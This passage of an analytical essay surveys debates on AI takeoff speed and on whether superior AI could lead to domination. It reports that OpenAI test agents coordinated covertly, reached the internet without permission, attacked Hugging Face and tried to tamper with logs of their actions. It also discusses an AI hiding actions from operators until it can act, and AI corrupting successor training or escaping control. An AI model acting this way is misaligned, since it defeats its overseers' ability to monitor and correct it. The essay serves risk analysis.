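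Yudkowsky answered that Hanson had grouped events that shared only a sudden rise in growth. He thought a forecast should start from what causes growth in each case, and that an AI redesigning itself has too little in common with farming. This is a reasonable objection to a forecast based on three events. But Yudkowsky's theory had even less of a track record, since nobody had used it to make a prediction that could be checked.

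Hanson's list of conditions that let one competitor pull ahead may be the most useful part of the exchange. They include unequal resources, wins that make the next win easier, and products whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. Leaked information and shared standards keep competitors close to one another. Needing inputs from one another has the same effect, because the winner's gains then benefit the rivals that supply it. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input.

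AI developers use similar methods, and some publish their models' weights, which can help rivals keep up. But the leaders have far more chips than most rivals and use their own models to build the next ones, which can help them pull ahead. Hanson's picture of many contributors fits fairly well, since language models learned from text that millions of people wrote. But he expected the next great change to come from emulations, software copies of individual human brains, and nobody had made one by the time language models were helping with AI research. The success of one fairly general training method across so many tasks also fits Yudkowsky's view better than the view that progress comes from slowly accumulating separate tools.

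### Continuous growth

Christiano took over the gradualist side of the argument with his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. His basic argument is that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, and a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would have almost as large an effect, so the worse version should arrive first and transform the world before the better one exists. The worse version would also improve itself, but more slowly.

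Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. The world economy normally grows by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years.

Yudkowsky's main counterexample was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. A fairly small number of genetic changes separates the two, yet humans have reached the moon and chimpanzees have made no progress toward it. Christiano replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for being useful or good at science. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, so a machine at a comparable stage would be far more valuable than a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point because, whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change had brought ability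 in a great many areas at once, and AI developers might find a similar change.

He also argued that smooth progress in ability can cause sudden changes in behaviour. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing from its operators would have good reason to wait, because they would probably catch it if it acted. Once it could hide everything, it could act. The argument assumes that the AI wants to do something its operators would stop.

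Christiano's test can also give an odd answer. Suppose AI-driven production makes up 1 per cent of the economy and quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent a year. If total output starts at 100, it is 106 after a year, then 121, 172 and 367. Output more than doubles in the fourth year, but rose by less than 80 per cent over the previous four. The test would call this a fast takeoff, although each part of the economy grew at a constant rate. If AI-driven production only doubled each year, output would double over four years and never quite double in one. The test therefore measures how quickly AI's effect on the economy grows, not whether AI itself improves smoothly. It could also identify a fast takeoff too late, since an AI or its owners might gain a great deal of power before they produced much.

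Much of what Christiano described had happened by late 2026. Limited systems were already useful, companies were training them to be more useful, and a weak self-improvement loop had started. But world output was not growing at anything close to 19 per cent, so the test had yet to give a result.

### Models built on compute

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, turned the continuous view into a quantitative model. In the model, AI can do a larger share of human work as effective compute grows. Davidson measured takeoff from when AI could do 20 per cent of that work, weighted by economic value, to when it could do all of it. His central estimate was about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

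How long a takeoff lasts depends mainly on how much more effective compute the last tasks need than the first. Forethought cites an Epoch estimate that effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year. At that rate, AI would cross a 10,000-fold gap in four years and a 100-fold gap in two. Davidson's model gives shorter times because AI starts to speed up the research and investors spend more once they see what AI can do.

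Epoch's own model, *GATE* (2025), adds the rest of the economy. Investment buys chips and pays for research into better hardware and software. The resulting effective compute lets AI take over new tasks and provides more digital workers for the tasks it already does. Output rises, and the economy reinvests part of it in AI. Users can change the assumptions, including the size of the gap just described and how much human work limits output when AI does everything else.

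*Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, reports that by default it projects 23 per cent growth in world output in 2027. If that rate continued, output would double in under three and a half years, which would satisfy Christiano's test. The 2027 projection is one of the few forecasts in the debate that people will be able to check soon.

The figure depends on enormous spending. In an early account of the results, Epoch AI said that investment in compute might exceed 10 per cent of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. It put the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or about half of what the world's workers earn in a year. The largest real commitments, such as OpenAI's Stargate project, were around $500 billion.

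The difference may mean that the world is investing far too little, as Epoch suggests, but it may equally mean that the model leaves out good reasons for caution. *GATE* solves for the choices of a single well-meaning planner who, in the basic version, knows how AI will develop. Real investors do not know this, and they compete with one another. An optional setting adds uncertainty, which would probably reduce investment. The model also leaves out shortages of data, which would slow automation, and AI's contribution to research outside AI, which would raise growth. It contains no rival firms, so it cannot show whether one firm would pull ahead of the others.

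Rising investment and the partial automation of AI research both fit these models. But it is hard to say where we are on Davidson's timeline, because Anthropic's index of how much research Claude leads covers one company's work, while Davidson's starting point concerns tasks across the whole economy.

### Software, chips and factories

Forethought separates three feedback loops that the compute models combine: AI can improve its software, improve the technology of its chips, or increase chip production. Forethought expects AI to take over this work in that order. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can record how their own staff do it. Chip research relies on physical experiments and on know-how that specialists pass on to apprentices. Chip production needs robots that can mine, build and operate machinery.

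The later loops add to the earlier ones, which gives three kinds of intelligence explosion:

| Explosion | What AI has to automate | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for effective compute to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| AI technology | AI and chip research | 75% | 10¹⁸-fold |
| Full industrial production | AI research, chip research and chip production | 90% | 10²³-fold |

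These odds assume that regulation and conflict do not interfere, and Forethought stresses that the figures are very rough. The chance of acceleration is highest for full production because twice as many robots could build twice as many new robots in the same time. Any improvement in the robots would then make each doubling faster than the last, unless raw materials became much harder to extract.

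Forethought describes three ways the loops could combine. In the gradual scenario, software and chip research are not enough on their own, so growth starts at about the pace of the early 2020s but eventually becomes extremely fast as factories multiply. In the bumpy one, software improves about a thousandfold, then slows until the hardware catches up. In the rapid one, software improves about a millionfold or more, which advances technology so much that the slower loops also start quickly. Effective compute might eventually double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. As evidence that physical production could keep up, Forethought points out that fruit flies, and therefore their brains, can double in number within days. The comparison is weak, as Forethought partly acknowledges, because a fruit fly's brain cannot run any program somebody chooses.

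Events so far match the expected order. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, which leaves software as the main remaining candidate. But nobody has yet seen software progress accelerate while the supply of chips stayed fixed, the observation that would best distinguish a software explosion from the slower kinds. Local opposition to data centres in the United States suggests that people could delay the industrial loop long before it reached a physical limit.

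### Services without a single agent

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI technology could improve recursively without any individual AI improving itself. People would build many AI services, each for a limited task such as designing a circuit, checking a proof or training another model. Some services would develop new ones. Progress could be very fast without requiring any agent to have all these abilities or pursue a long-term goal of its own. Many organizations could also offer and combine such services, so the gains would not have to go to one owner.

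Drexler's model describes the present loop rather well. Improvement happens mostly at the level of a whole laboratory, and A-Evolve-Training used several agents with separate jobs to improve a model. But the services come from a few general-purpose models, not the many specialized systems Drexler had in mind. Companies are also trying to build agents that work for longer with less direction, because customers will pay for an agent that can handle a whole project. The attack on Hugging Face fits his model least well, because OpenAI's agents had a limited task and went well outside it.

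### Normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between the invention of new methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products. Even when invention is fast, adoption takes time because firms have to reorganize their work, employees have to learn new habits, and companies have to satisfy regulators in areas where mistakes can kill people. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant.

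They also expect the need for real-world feedback to limit how fast AI can learn many skills. A developer can test a program in seconds, but can learn whether a system is safe in hospitals only by introducing it there gradually.

The wider economy has behaved much as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, with test scores rising far faster than output. Even the technical workers in METR's survey, who said AI made them three times as fast, reported a much smaller gain in value. The main difficulty for their model is that a self-improvement loop does not depend on the wider economy adopting AI. An AI company can use its models on its own code before anyone else has them. It needs little outside permission, can change its methods in weeks, and has a strong incentive to do so. Anthropic's engineers handed most of their coding to AI within about three years. AI could therefore spread slowly through hospitals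 and law firms while improving quickly at the companies that make it. The limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe would then apply mostly to what happened after that improvement, unless AI research also needed the same slow feedback.

### Sudden jumps without self-improvement

Progress can also jump for reasons unrelated to feedback. AI Impacts looked for past technologies that had suddenly broken with their trends and found ten events that each brought more than a century's progress at the earlier rate. They include the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons, and a material discovered in 1987 that conducts electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier materials did. Christiano calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his view. Most technologies the group studied had no jump that large, so such jumps are uncommon.

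The group has also listed reasons why AI might jump. Developers might discover one crucial algorithm. A system might pass a threshold of usefulness, such as becoming slightly cheaper than a human worker, after which demand rises suddenly. Copying could also produce a jump, because training a model takes far more computing than running it once. A company that finishes training can immediately run a huge number of copies, so the supply of a skill could go from almost nothing to millions of workers, even if the model was only a little better than the last.

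Some events of 2026 look like jumps. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that in April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest gains in cyber ability since it began testing. Anthropic's faster progress may also include a single jump at Mythos. Scores that combine many tests, such as Epoch's index, have risen much more smoothly, which suggests that jumps are more common in particular skills than in overall ability. A jump looks like the start of an explosion at first, and only the pace of the next few models can distinguish them, because progress should return to roughly its old rate after a jump.

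### What a four-month lead is worth

Whether one project could dominate depends on how a lead in time becomes a lead in capability. Suppose a follower goes through the same stages as the leader, four months later. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower, even after two years, when both are 64 times as capable as when they started.

Now suppose that capability grows as 1 divided by the time left before a vertical asymptote. When the leader has t months left, the follower has t + 4, so

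leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = (t + 4) ÷ t

With 12 months left, the leader is 1.33 times as capable as its rival (16 ÷ 12). The ratio rises to 2 with four months left and to 5 with one month left. A year before the asymptote, the lead therefore gives a smaller advantage than it does under steady doubling, and the rival could easily take false comfort from that.

Capability can't become infinite in a finite time if each generation takes some minimum time, but a short doubling time can still turn a short lead into a large advantage. If capability doubles every month, a four-month lead makes the leader 16 times as capable. If it doubles twice a month, the ratio is 256. Slower growth helps the follower. If capability doubles every eight months, the same lead makes the leader only 1.4 times as capable.

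The nearest rivals are less than four months apart on some measures. Among the released models in Epoch AI's data up to May 2026, OpenAI's best scored 159 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155. The four-point gap between OpenAI and Meta is about three months of progress at the recent rate of 15 points a year. It is also within the margin of error, because the top model's true score could plausibly be from 156 to 167.

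Epoch AI has measured the lag most carefully for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Between January and May 2026, the best of them were an average of four months behind the best closed models, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. This rule is generous because an open model counts as having caught up if there is at least a 5 per cent chance that it is ahead. When Epoch required the open model's score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

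The average gap in scores was 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11. At 15 points a year, a gain of 8 points takes a little over six months, so the stricter figure is probably the better one to use. The gap equals a roughly 3.5-fold difference in software efficiency, by Cunningham and colleagues' rule that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points.

The lag of open models varies with the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists findings of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months on cyber tasks, both from autumn 2026. AISI put the cyber lag at four to seven months for GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, down from six to ten months for earlier models. It is therefore unclear whether open models are falling further behind or catching up.

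Epoch thinks its general estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more closely to the public ones, and leading companies do not release all their best models. A company in the middle of a fast takeoff would have even more reason to keep its newest models to itself. Followers learn from the leaders' published work and from using their products, and some train their models on the answers of a leader's model, so the lag measured before a takeoff might be a poor guide to the lag afterwards.

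The lag in months can also stay the same while the gap in ability grows. At 15 points a year, a four-month lag is a gap of 5 points. At the 29 points a year that METR's assessment implies for Anthropic, the same lag is a gap of nearly 10 points, if the two indexes use similar scales. The gap in points is therefore a better warning sign than the lag in months.

A system that is months behind can still be useful and dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the open model it had placed six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000.

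## From greater intelligence to domination

An AI could be better than people at research, planning and invention and still have no power over anybody. To dominate, the AI or its owners would have to use its abilities to gain resources, and then use those resources to reach a position that others could not contest. Most disputes about whether greater intelligence would lead to domination concern how far intelligence alone can accomplish either step.

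Getting resources is the easier part of going from greater intelligence to domination. A system that plans well could run a profitable business or break into a computer network. It could sell its inventions or use them as weapons. If it were persuasive, it could attract money and people willing to act for it. If its copies coordinated well, thousands of them could work on one plan. It could then spend its gains on more chips to run more copies.

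Even a rich and intelligent AI is not dominant while others can switch off its computers, cut off its electricity, take its owners to court or defeat it by force. It might become dominant if it controlled its own supplies, if people came to depend on it too much to switch it off, or if it had weapons that nobody could defend against.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 went only part of the way to domination. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to take cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. As Chan and colleagues describe it, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face's systems for private information and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, and OpenAI contained the agents.

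### Humans and gorillas

Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival depends mostly on what people do. Mountain gorillas have recovered to more than a thousand since the 1980s because people decided to protect them, but people could have cleared their forests instead. Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the prospect that humans will end up in a similar position, according to Shortform's summary of his book *Human Compatible*.

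Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that intelligence gives humans power over other species. He expects humans to build machines more intelligent than themselves, so they will need a way to keep power forever over something more powerful than they are. He quotes Alan Turing, who told an audience in Manchester in 1951 that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

*AGI safety from first principles* calls its version the "second species" argument. People control the world because their intelligence lets them run complex societies and use advanced technology. If AI systems became better than people at the tasks this control depends on, and did not want to obey, humanity would be only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. The argument also assumes that the systems will be autonomous agents with large, long-term goals that conflict with what people want.

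The comparison with gorillas shows that a mental advantage can outweigh a physical one. It also shows that the more intelligent side can do harm without being hostile, since gorillas lost most of their forest to people who wanted farmland and timber. But gorillas did not design humans or choose what humans would want. People train AI systems and can test them before giving them any power, although the tests may miss a great deal.

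The comparison between humans and gorillas also involves a very large gap in intelligence, so it provides little evidence about a system that is only somewhat more capable than a good scientist. Among people, the most intelligent seldom run governments or armies, and a brilliant prisoner usually stays in prison. These examples don't seem to refute the comparison, because the difference between any two people is tiny next to the difference between a person and a gorilla.

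### Brains or culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that humans owe their dominance mainly to what they learn from one another, not to what each person can work out alone. One example is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people lived well there, partly on cakes made from a fern called nardoo. Burke and Wills also made nardoo cakes, but they did not know how to remove the plant's toxin and wasted away while eating large amounts of nardoo. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers were presumably as intelligent as the Yandruwandha, but they lacked knowledge that had taken many generations to accumulate.

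*How Smart Are Humans?* raises an objection to the gorilla analogy. Suppose humans are only about 1.5 times as intelligent as other apes, and the rest of their advantage came from language, which let them share and accumulate complex ideas. Orangutans with language might then eventually outcompete humans without it. A species can acquire language only once, so a further gain in intelligence might not bring another advantage of the same size. The post concludes that AI might reach the level of genius but not become godlike.

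History gives this some support. People's brains have hardly changed in ten thousand years, while their power over gorillas has grown enormously. The post's other evidence, about children who grew up without language, is weak because abuse or disability could explain their slow development. Culture is also hard to separate from the brain that acquires it. Chimpanzees raised by psychologists in human homes picked up some habits and signs but never came close to taking part in human culture.

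A reply to the post points out that even if Henrich is right, AI may have the same advantage in a stronger form. A student needs years to learn what an expert knows and usually learns only part of it, whereas a developer can copy an expert AI exactly. Copying also gives AI the numbers that human societies get from large populations. The reply adds that humans probably have a rather crude version of whatever made them dominant, since otherwise they would have taken over earlier. More speculatively, two AI systems might be able to merge what they have learned.

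The post's author accepts that unchecked AI systems would end up with most of the power on Earth in any plausible scenario. The disagreement is about how people could check them. If the AI systems' advantage comes from having many copies that can share knowledge, developers could keep the copies apart, oversee each one separately and limit their chips and memory. These measures wouldn't help much against a single mind far beyond human understanding. Another reply's objection is that a large group of cooperating AI systems would be just as hard to oversee as one superintelligence. The Hugging Face attack supports this objection, because OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate when they were meant to work separately.

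### Many kinds of intelligence

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2017 that "smarter than humans" means very little, because intelligence is not a single quantity. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Squirrels remember where they left thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and calculators have long been better than people at arithmetic. Kelly expects AI to produce many unfamiliar kinds of mind, each with its own strengths and weaknesses. He compares them with the machines of the industrial revolution, which as a group can outdo any human body, although no single machine beats an average person at everything.

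Russell agrees that there is no single scale of intelligence. A search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan, and a chess program is good at planning but has no memory, so AI will not overtake human intelligence at a single moment. But he thinks that by the time AI systems can do everything people can, they will already be far ahead in many areas because of their speed and memory.

Dominating others doesn't require being better than them at everything. People control the woods that squirrels live in, even though squirrels are better at remembering where they buried acorns. The second-species argument requires AI to be better than people only at the tasks that give people control, such as organizing large groups, developing technology and fighting. Kelly's objection is still a useful reminder that an AI could be far ahead in mathematics for years without having these abilities. Chan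 and colleagues note that this would give society more time to respond.

Kelly also objects to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Physicists a thousand times as clever as today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles. Simulations can narrow down what to test, but they are fast only because they leave things out.

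The need for physical experiments is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could invent a decisive weapon in an afternoon. It is less of an obstacle to gaining power by breaking into computers, trading in financial markets or winning people over, which require little new science. Russell estimates that giving everyone on Earth a respectable living standard by rich-country norms would take an almost tenfold increase in world output, and argues that general-purpose AI could achieve this by using existing technology better and on a larger scale. The last tenfold increase in world output per person took 190 years, from 1820 to 2010. Russell's estimate concerns prosperity, but an organization that could use existing technology that much better than its rivals would also be very hard to resist.

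In 2017, Kelly found no evidence that AI's abilities were growing exponentially, but that part of his essay is out of date. Chan and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024.

### A test of persuasion

Persuasion is the step from greater intelligence to domination that researchers have tested most directly against skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. They released the results in June and later added a follow-up.

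In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI or human persuader and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

The human persuaders had strong incentives, and several groups prepared extensively. One group comprised the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people. Another comprised 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

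| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

After talking to an AI, 48 per cent of participants who had initially opposed the position supported it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. In the experiments with laypeople and debaters, none of the 275 human persuaders was reliably better than the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This reduced the AI's lead to 4.1 points, but the debaters' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

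The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human-length messages and human delays. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12, and across the groups, more claims went with more persuasion. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants largely could not tell them apart. The AI therefore probably won because it wrote more and faster, not because it understood people better.

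In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on attitudes faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, with little at stake. The experiments are strong evidence that AI can out-argue experts by text, but weak evidence that it could talk an official into handing over control of something important. AI's practical advantage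 may be greater than the scores suggest, because one system can hold as many conversations at once as its chips allow and can return to the same people as the effect wears off.

### Exclusion and coexistence

A more capable competitor does not always eliminate a weaker one. People have not eliminated bees, for example, partly because bees live on nectar that people cannot gather and partly because farmers need bees to pollinate crops. But wild bees do badly where people want to use the same land for something else.

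Ecologists describe this with equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s. Let W and S be the numbers of a weaker and a stronger species. K_W and K_S are the numbers that the environment could support if each lived alone, and g and h are their growth rates when rare. Each additional member of S takes up as much of the weaker species' room as *a* members of W would, and each member of W takes up as much of the stronger species' room as *b* members of S would. Then

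growth of W = g × W × (1 − (W + aS) ÷ K_W)

growth of S = h × S × (1 − (S + bW) ÷ K_S)

The weaker species survives if it can still increase when it is rare and the stronger one has filled the environment, which requires a × K_S to be less than K_W. The stronger one survives if b × K_W is less than K_S. When both conditions hold, the two coexist.

Suppose K_W is 600, K_S is 1,000 and *b* is 0.5. If the species use fairly different resources, so that *a* is 0.4, then *a* × K_S is 400. This is less than K_W, so both species survive, with the weaker settling at 250 and the stronger at 875. If they compete more directly and *a* is 0.8, then *a* × K_S is 800, which is more than K_W, so the weaker species dies out and the stronger rises to 1,000. The growth rates affect how quickly this happens but not which species survives. The Russian biologist Georgy Gause observed both outcomes in the 1930s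 with single-celled *Paramecium*. One species drove out another that ate the same food, but two species that fed in different parts of the tube lived together.

It is hard to judge how much people and AI overlap in the resources they need and the work they do. AI systems do not need food or clean air, and could run in deserts where few people live. But they use electricity, metals and land, and they can do more kinds of human work as their abilities become more general.

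The equations assume the environment can support only a fixed number of each species, but a competitor that keeps inventing things can raise its own limit. In the example where both species survive, the weaker one disappears once K_S reaches 1,500, even though *a* is still 0.4. This is roughly how humans came to threaten animals that had lived alongside them for thousands of years. The model also leaves out choice. People protect some species and hunt others, and an AI or its owners could do either. For now, AI systems depend on people to build and repair their hardware, which is closer to cooperation than competition.

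The examples of gorillas and bees show that a weaker species can survive alongside a stronger one, but not that it can avoid domination. Gorillas survive at less than half their former numbers, and their future depends on what humans do.

### Trade with a stronger partner

Economists have a more hopeful argument, called comparative advantage, which goes back to David Ricardo in 1817. Two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, because each can specialize in what it gives up least to produce.

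Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or inspect 10 buildings in an hour, while a person can write one report or inspect one building. To inspect one building, the AI has to forgo writing 10 reports, while the person forgoes only one. If the AI gives the person four reports for each inspection, both are better off, because the person gets four reports for an hour's work instead of one, and the AI gives up four reports instead of 10.

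The theory shows that the person will have something to sell, but not that they will earn enough to live on. Nobody will pay a person more for an inspection than an AI charges for one of the same quality. If chips are scarce and an hour of the AI's time costs $1,000, its inspections cost $100 each, and a person who does one an hour could earn up to $100 an hour. If companies keep adding chips until an hour of the AI's time costs $1, that limit falls to 10 cents an hour. Russell adds that land and perhaps raw materials would become relatively more expensive, so the cost of living might not fall as quickly as wages. According to a passage quoted in The Next Web's review of *Human Compatible*, people who cannot compete for the remaining highly skilled jobs could end up with wages below the poverty line.

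The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. Comparative advantage did not save them, because the work they could still do was worth less than their feed and stabling. Unlike horses, people can own property and vote. They could live well without wages if they owned shares in the AI companies or taxed them, and some customers will always pay more for a human teacher or musician. But these protections depend on law and politics rather than on gains from trade.

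The theory of comparative advantage also covers only the choice between trading and not trading, but a much stronger party may be able to take what it wants. It has a reason to trade only while taking would leave it worse off than trading, or while something, such as a court or its own goals, stops it from taking.

### AI's own aims and its owners' aims

Either an AI system or the people who own it could come to dominate. The AI would need to have goals that conflict with people's and act on them, whereas its owners could dominate others by using a perfectly obedient system. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which Chan and colleagues released on 28 September 2026, treats these as separate dangers. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who work at companies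 the warning concerns.

In the first case, people lose control gradually as they do less of the research themselves. They have fewer chances to notice that something is wrong, and eventually less of the expertise needed to fix it. A system with its own aims could corrupt the training of its successors. It could also keep running on computers outside its developers' control, as part of a network that would be hard to shut down. Chan and colleagues think the worst outcomes include human extinction.

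In the second case, courts, rival companies and foreign states can restrain an actor only while it cannot vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre them all. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and fear of this could lead its rivals to attack first. A company or faction with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade the most important officials.

Rulers also need other people to carry out their orders. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. An obedient AI in their place would have removed that obstacle. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs.

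The owners of AI could gain influence without a coup or a war. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, the companies that supply it could affect the results by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Cheap persuasive AI could also help small charities and campaigns compete with richer opponents, so the effect on the balance of power is uncertain.

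Chan and colleagues mention several things that could prevent either kind of domination. Rivals may acquire similar technology quickly, and progress may help defenders more than attackers in some fields. Experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow the use of new inventions. AI could also speed up safety research. How much these would help depends partly on the size of the leader's advantage and whether the leader uses its best systems before others know they exist.

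Measures against one danger can make the other worse. Keeping the most capable systems in a few isolated data centres would make it harder for them to escape, but very few people would control them. If the systems were shared widely instead, rivals could check one another more easily, but a dangerous system would be harder to recall. Chan and colleagues suggest isolating some automated research, but they also warn that a government with the power to slow AI development could hold back every company except the one it favours. To protect people from those in power, they propose giving citizens access to capable AI and requiring government AI systems to obey the law.

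Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the debate about rogue AI distracts from a more basic danger, the power that superintelligence would give to whoever uses it. Superintelligence could make dangerous technologies much easier to create, and a group that could never rule the world might still use them to do enormous harm. Chan and colleagues give the example of biology, where AI could help design both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

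An AI's power could also become hard to distinguish from its owner's. An owner who relies on an AI for plans, information and enforcement may be unable to tell whether its advice serves the owner's interests. The owner would still give the orders, but the AI could determine many of the outcomes by choosing what information the owner receives.
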